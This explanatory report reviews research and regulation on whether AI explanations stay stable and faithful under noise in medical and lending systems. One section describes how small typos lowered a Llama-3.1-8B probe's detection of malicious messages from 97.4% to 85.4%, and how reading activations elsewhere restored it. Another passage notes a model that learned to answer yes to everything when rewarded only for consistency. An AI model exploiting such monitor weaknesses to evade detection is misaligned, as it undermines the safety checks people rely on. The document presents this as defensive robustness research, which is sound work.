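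In the language model GPT-2, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time when the input was paraphrased, and those farthest from it only 0.6% of the time. Features active on at least half of the inputs nearly always survived, but those active on 0.5% to 5% survived much less often. When the number of features kept (k) rose from 32 to 128, the survival rate of these rarer features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the autoencoder reproduced the model's activity more accurately. If a rare disease has its own feature, that feature may be among the least reliable.

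Some of these losses may be correct, since a rare feature can represent a particular word that the paraphrase removed. But when Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoder to keep rare features ranked above their closest competitors, the survival rate of rare features rose by 8.8 points. The autoencoder still reproduced the model's activity about as accurately, which suggests that at least part of the instability was avoidable.

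The opposite failure, a feature list that hardly changes when the meaning does, may be more dangerous. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the example of a record that says 8 doses instead of 3. Balogh measured the relative change in the list of feature activities z:

response = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖

Adding a training penalty for uneven responses to edits strengthened the weakest responses in all three language models tested, and did the same for pairs of radiology sentences not included in the training. But the weakest responses grew for all six main kinds of edit, which included typos and synonyms as well as negations and changed numbers. A doctor would want the explanation to react to a changed dose and ignore a misspelling, so a stronger reaction to both is only partly useful.

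### Typos and probes

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested how typing errors affect a probe that detects malicious messages. The probe reads the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. The researchers added an average of 3.3 small errors per message, such as a neighbouring letter on the keyboard or a full stop in place of a question mark. With the probe's false alarm rate held at 1%, the share of malicious messages it detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

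The probability that the probe ranks a random malicious message above a random harmless one fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the scores of many malicious messages dropped below the alarm threshold.

A typo strongly affects the model's internal activity, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The probe was vulnerable because it reads the activity at the end of the message, where several of the errors were. When David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and read the activity there instead, the loss shrank from 12.0 points to 0.6. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss to 0.9 points, but that probe still lost 4.5 points when every second word had a typo.

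This may explain why the probes that Li and colleagues tested missed only a few more cases under deliberate attack, at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues also added a short phrase after each text to draw out what the text was about. However, the two studies used different tasks and thresholds, and neither tested probes on medical records.

### Internal features in medical models

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, examined how rewording a question affects the internal features of MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. Rephrasing changed its answer to 14.6% of 158 yes-or-no questions. In one case, it answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?", which mean the same thing. The activation of one feature, number 3818, rose from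 0 to 268 between the two.

To test whether this feature contributed to the change, the researchers removed the difference in its activity and let the model continue. The answer returned to yes, and the model recovered 28% of the lost margin between yes and no, compared with an average of 8% for ten other features. The feature's activity changed in only 3 of 30 pairs of questions where the answer had not changed.

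This is a direct measurement of a medical model's features changing while its answer stays the same, but it covers only one feature, which the researchers chose because it had changed in a case where the answer flipped. The feature's meaning is also unclear. Sadanandan and Behzadan think it detects whether a question asks about the presence of a disease, but both questions about the fluid ask about that and only one activated the feature.

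Other work on medical features addresses questions other than noisy input. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten features can recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance, but this does not show whether the same ten would be active on a grainier scan. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* that only 21% of the features from a health-record model reappeared when they trained the autoencoder with a different random seed. This result concerns retraining, not noise in a patient's record. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that do reappear after retraining carry most of the useful signal, which is somewhat reassuring.

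Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried to make MedGemma's answers more consistent. When they trained it only to give the same answer to paraphrased questions, it learned to say yes to every question. Rewarding correct answers as well prevented this and cut the share of answers that changed under paraphrasing from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results cover only the model's answers, so they don't show whether its internal features also became more stable.

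## Which tests would justify relying on an explanation?

A hospital or bank needs to test explanations before anyone relies on them. Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) propose testing four criteria in a fixed order. Developers first check consistency (stability), then plausibility, then fidelity (faithfulness), all of which they can test on stored data. If an explanation passes, clinicians do a task with and without it to test the fourth criterion, usefulness. This order keeps poor explanations out of expensive studies with people.

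A scorecard accompanies the device. One part describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, its assumptions, its known failures and how the developer validated it. The other gives the results for the criteria. The framework is a research proposal, so manufacturers do not have to follow it.

### Mammograms with a known lesion

Lago and colleagues tested the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion in a known place. They had trained a network on lesions with a radius of 7 mm, and it found these perfectly in fatty breasts. They tested it on lesions of 5 mm so that it would sometimes fail. They explained its output with Eigen CAM, which extracts the main pattern from the network's feature maps, and Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records the effect.

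The researchers then changed the X-ray dose or rotated the image. The network's accuracy stayed stable, but the similarity between the old and new heatmaps varied notably.

Lowering the radiation dose is a realistic way to make medical images noisier. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, so the relative noise is about 1/√N. That is 1% at 10,000 photons and 2% at a quarter of the dose. A hospital that lowers the dose to protect patients could therefore get different heatmaps with no loss of accuracy, in which case checking accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

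The experiment is a limited guide to practice. Accuracy is an average, so some individual predictions may have changed along with their heatmaps even though accuracy stayed stable. The rotation in the published example is 50 degrees, far more than a patient would move by accident.

Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions better than Eigen CAM's, and it also did better on fidelity. Hiding the region that Eigen CAM highlighted most left the network about as accurate, which suggests that the network did not need that region.

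Another example shows how hard it is to score fidelity. When the researchers hid the region that was brightest in the heatmap, the prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot. They counted this as a sign of high fidelity, although in the consistency test the same pattern counts against the method. The tests differ because the fidelity test removes the region that the heatmap highlighted. But if the prediction does not change after the removal, the network did not depend on that region alone, so the example is weak evidence of fidelity.

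Following the order of the criteria can also lead a developer to miss a flaw in the model. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the image background. A faithful heatmap would highlight that information and fail the plausibility test, so a developer who followed the order strictly would discard the heatmap that revealed the flaw. Someone checking whether a model relies on such shortcuts should therefore test fidelity before plausibility.

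Lago and colleagues set no pass mark for any criterion. They say that pass marks must be defined and justified for each application, since one may need high consistency and another better fidelity.

### From criteria to a test sequence

An individual hospital or bank can apply the criteria by following the steps below in order. Steps marked "Inferred" follow from the evidence on noise and bias, but none of the sources in the table prescribes them.

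| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision that the explanation will support | Lago and colleagues' scorecard |
| 2. Measure the noise with repeated readings | Inferred |
| 3. Count only cases whose prediction held | Agarwal and colleagues' stability measures |
| 4. Define failure as a change that would alter the decision | Inferred |
| 5. Add known offsets, by site and by group | Inferred |
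| 6. Check faithfulness where the truth is known | Lago and colleagues |
| 7. Compare explanation methods | Elangovan and Ting |
| 8. Test with users | Lago and colleagues |
| 9. Repeat at each new site | Inferred |

Which changes in an explanation matter depends on the decision it is used for. The hospital's linear risk score raises an alarm when it is more than 1.5 above average. Suppose the doctor then starts by giving oxygen if oxygen contributed most to the score, and by checking the patient's circulation if lactate did. A change in the explanation then matters only if it changes which of the two contributed more.

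To measure the noise, a nurse can take two oximeter readings a few seconds apart. If t is the true saturation, b the bias and e the noise, the readings and their difference are

x₁ = t + b + e₁ and x₂ = t + b + e₂

x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂

If the errors are independent, the variance of the differences is twice the variance of the noise, so dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2 gives the standard deviation of the noise. For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Bias does not distort this estimate because it cancels out of the differences.

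Steps 3 and 4 can give very different results for different patients. For the patient with a lactate of 3 and a saturation of 90, noise of 2 points never changed the main reason as long as both readings raised the alarm. For a patient with a lactate of 4.2 and the same saturation, lactate contributes 1.1 and oxygen 1.2. A single reading raises the alarm about 98% of the time, and lactate is the main reason in about 39% of those cases. When two readings both raise the alarm, they give different main reasons 47% of the time. The test patients should therefore be a random sample of those the hospital treats.

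A general similarity score would be a poor measure of whether a change in the explanation affects the doctor's decision. A drop in the oxygen contribution from 1.2 to 1.0 is small but reverses the order of the contributions, while a rise from 1.2 to 2.4 is large but doesn't change what the doctor does. The hospital should also report how many predictions changed, because leaving those cases out without reporting them could make an erratic model look good.

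The hospital may be able to repair an explanation that fails. Suppose the hospital reports the two contributions as tied unless they differ by more than 0.8, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise in the oxygen contribution. For the patient with a lactate of 4.2, lactate could then rank first only if oxygen contributed less than 0.3, in which case the score would be too low to trigger an alarm. Noise could still change "tied" to "mainly oxygen", but it could no longer make the doctor switch from one treatment to the other. However, the explanation would give no clear main reason for many patients.

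### Known offsets and known marks

Testers can study the effect of a bias by adding one deliberately. Martin and colleagues measured a skin-tone difference of 0.6 to 1.5 points in oximeter readings, so a tester could add that much to accurate readings and see which explanations change. For the patient with a lactate of 4.2, adding even 0.6 points puts lactate first, because the oxygen contribution falls to 1.08. For the patient with a lactate of 3, putting lactate first takes more than 3.5 points. The tester should run this test separately for each group and for each hospital's devices. The test shows how much harm a bias would do, but it can't show whether the bias exists.

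For images, the equivalent is to add a mark that has no medical meaning. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to photographs of the retina and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped before and after, where 1 is a perfect match. In one of the systems it tested, explanations for the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, scored 0.96 to 0.98 with the date. With the logo, they scored 0.98 on one collection of photographs but 0.45 on another. Explanations for blood vessels scored 0.66 to 0.72 with the date and 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo. Testing only the date, or only one collection, could have missed the worst results.

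### Checking faithfulness where the truth is known

Lago and colleagues recommend a white-box check, which applies an explanation method to a model whose calculation people can read. The linear risk score could serve as that model. SHAP would pass because it returns the exact contribution of each input to the score. The entropy-regularized version of Integrated Gradients would fail because it ranked lactate above oxygen when oxygen mattered more. Failing the check is a clear warning about a method, although passing it doesn't guarantee that the method is faithful to a deep network.

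Banks can build larger tests in the same way. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the researchers knew each feature's true importance. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, though most correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20.

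They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the features by importance with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times and compared the rankings of the top 10 features with the true ones, using Spearman's rank correlation:

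ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. With independent features, ρ was close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values.

A value in that range is possible even when a method makes a serious mistake. If a method ranks the most important of 10 features last but keeps the other nine in the correct order, that feature moves nine places and the others move one place each, so Σd² is 81 + 9 = 90 and ρ is 0.45. Cickovic and Serafino found runs in which one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten.

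However, the comparison tests the model and the explanation method together. If a random forest relies on a correlated substitute for the true cause, as the loan model did with house prices, a faithful explanation should rank the substitute highly. Low agreement with the true weights is therefore a good reason not to treat the ranking as a list of what drives repayment, but it does not prove that the explanation misdescribes the model. A white-box check would show whether the disagreement comes from the model, the explanation method, or both.

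Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting importance for groups of related features, such as all those describing credit behaviour. This would avoid arbitrary choices between near-duplicates, although defining the groups can itself require research. They also recommend examining how a model's output responds to structured "what if" changes to its inputs.

Medical researchers can sometimes check an explanation against a map of the changes that accompany a disease. For people who developed Alzheimer's disease between two brain scans, they can make this map by subtracting one scan from the other. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, report that explanations from models that generate images matched such maps much better than class activation maps, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients. This comparison tests whether an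 explanation finds the disease, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a classifier makes its diagnosis from one shrunken region and ignores the rest, a faithful explanation will cover only part of the map.

### Other methods, users and sites

Since stability depends on the explanation method as well as the network, the hospital should test more than one method. Elangovan and Ting found that DenseNet201 scored similarly under both of their methods, while ResNet50V2's scores depended on the method. They attribute this difference to how each network's layers are connected, densely in DenseNet201 and through shortcuts in ResNet50V2. A hospital that replaces its network should therefore repeat the comparison, even if the new network is equally accurate.

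Checks on stored data cannot replace a study with users. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, recommends tests of faithfulness and stability as preparation for such studies. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype networks, which Rudin favours for images, recommends five levels of evaluation and warns that passing one does not imply passing another. For example, a prototype can drive a prediction without meaning anything to a doctor.

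Lago and colleagues would count an explanation as useful if it helps people do a task either better or faster. Speed alone is a risky criterion, since doctors may also accept wrong predictions faster. An explanation's format can affect both speed and accuracy. In an experiment they cite, people took 140% longer to use a structured diagram than a heatmap, but adding interactive arrows to the diagram cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

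A new site has its own devices and patients, so the noise, the offsets and the share of borderline cases can change. In the cross-hospital X-ray study, a rule about heatmaps learned at one hospital led to the wrong conclusion at another.

### One acceptance rule

To test an explanation against random noise, a hospital could draw patients at random, take two readings from each and keep the first 59 for whom both readings raise the alarm. It would accept the explanation only if the main reason given for the alarm is the same in both readings for all 59.

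If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 59 patients in a row without a failure would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

and it would be smaller still for a higher failure rate. After 59 passes, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. If a wrong reason could lead to a dangerous treatment, it might want a limit of 1%, which takes 299 patients without a failure.

The rule often rejects good explanations. If the true failure rate is only 1%, the chance of passing is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. Allowing a few failures in a larger sample gives the same protection against a 5% failure rate and rejects fewer good explanations:

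| Failures allowed | Patients needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The hospital must choose a row before it starts testing. If it kept testing until it had 59 consecutive passes, almost any explanation would eventually succeed.

The 59 cases must also be independent. Fifty-nine pairs of readings from one patient would show only that the explanation is stable for that patient. An overall result also doesn't show that the explanation is stable for each group. If a tenth of the patients have darker skin, the sample will contain about six of them, and six passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Supporting the same claim for each of two groups at each of two hospitals requires 59 patients in each of the four combinations, or 236 in total.

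Even then, the result covers only the kind of noise in the test. Suppose an oximeter has noise of only 0.5 points but reads 3 points too high. For a patient with a lactate of 5 and a true saturation of 87, oxygen should contribute 1.8 and lactate 1.5. The oximeter shows about 90, so the recorded oxygen contributes about 1.2 and lactate becomes the main reason. Noise would have to move the oxygen contribution by three standard deviations to reverse that order. A sample of 59 such patients would pass about 85% of the time, although nearly every explanation would give the wrong main reason. The sequence therefore tests offsets separately.

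The result also applies only to the tested version of the model and explanation method. If the hospital retrains the model or starts using it for less severely ill patients, it has to test again.

### How rarely researchers run such tests

Munroe and colleagues reviewed 75 studies that used explainable deep learning on brain images and found that 62 did not evaluate robustness. The other 13 tested it by varying the training data, the image preprocessing, or the settings of the model and explanation method. The review treats continuity, meaning that similar images get similar explanations, as a separate property.

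Some of the studies that did test robustness used a lenient standard. One compared maps from networks trained on two datasets and found a correlation of 0.59, which the review counts as evidence of stability. The correlation was statistically significant, but one map accounted for only about 35% of the variation in the other. A doctor choosing a biopsy site would need much closer agreement.

Researchers often skip validation as well. Of the same 75 studies, 26 did not check whether their explanations were biologically valid, and 31 checked only qualitatively, for instance by noting that earlier studies had mentioned the same brain regions. The other 18 numerically compared the explanations with a reference. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) cites similar results for cardiology from a review of 213 studies by Salih and colleagues, in which 43% did not validate their explanations,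 37% relied only on comparison with the literature and 11% involved clinical experts.

Tests with users are rarer still for some methods. *Deep Prototype Learning* found only two studies that tested prototype explanations with people. One involved a medical student and one non-expert. The other was the experiment on estimating the age of a pregnancy, which had ten clinicians. Seeing the model's predictions reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but adding explanations did not significantly reduce it further.

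These figures describe research papers. Manufacturers may run tests they do not publish, but outsiders would find it hard to know whether they do. Elangovan and Ting cite evidence that explainability varies substantially across the AI systems the FDA has cleared. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, cite a study by Fehr and colleagues that found significant gaps in the documentation of medical AI products certified for sale in Europe.

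### What regulators require

The main US rules for medical devices and lending, and the main EU rules for high-risk AI, set no threshold for how stable an explanation must be.

The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the draft recommends that manufacturers document how they validated the device's performance and provide labelling that clearly explains what the AI does and its limits. These recommendations cover the device as a whole. The FDA later put the final version on the lower-priority list of an agenda for device guidance.

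Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, but the article does not specify how accurate or stable the explanation must be. An organisation that bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems must, on request, give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

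The right in Article 86 covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. AI safety components of products, such as those in robot-assisted surgery, are also high-risk, but through Annex I. Article 86 does not cover a medical device that is high-risk only through Annex I.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for classifying and building high-risk systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right to an explanation took effect, but it is doubtful whether a rejected loan applicant can enforce that right before December 2027, because the rules that make a credit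 score "high-risk" do not yet apply. Suppliers can also keep selling a system without meeting the new obligations if it was lawfully on the market before its deadline and they do not significantly change its design.

The technical standards that accompany the Act could still set a numerical threshold, because a system that conforms to them counts as complying with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development after missing deadlines in April and August 2025.

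US lending rules come closest to requiring faithfulness. A lender that rejects an applicant must disclose the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. So if the lender recorded the applicant's income wrongly, "income" can still be an accurate reason under the rule, even if the true income would have been high enough.

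The commentary also allows more than one baseline. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who barely passed. These can give different main reasons for the same applicant:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Credit history | 50 | 65 | 70 |

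Compared with all applicants, this hypothetical applicant falls short by 30 points on income and 15 on credit history. Compared with those who barely passed, the shortfall is 10 points on income and 20 on credit history, so the main reason changes. Both explanations are faithful to the score, so a stability test for lending has to keep the baseline fixed. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so when there are many factors, the choice of baseline can also determine which ones the applicant is told about.

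The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars that gave more specific advice, one from 2022 on rejection notices for decisions based on complex algorithms and one from 2023 on the sample forms for such notices. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, but the commentary's requirement of accurate reasons does not depend on them.

Banks also follow federal guidance on managing the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of those regulators, as saying that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements".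 A bank that wants to limit how often noise changes the reasons it gives applicants has to set that limit itself.
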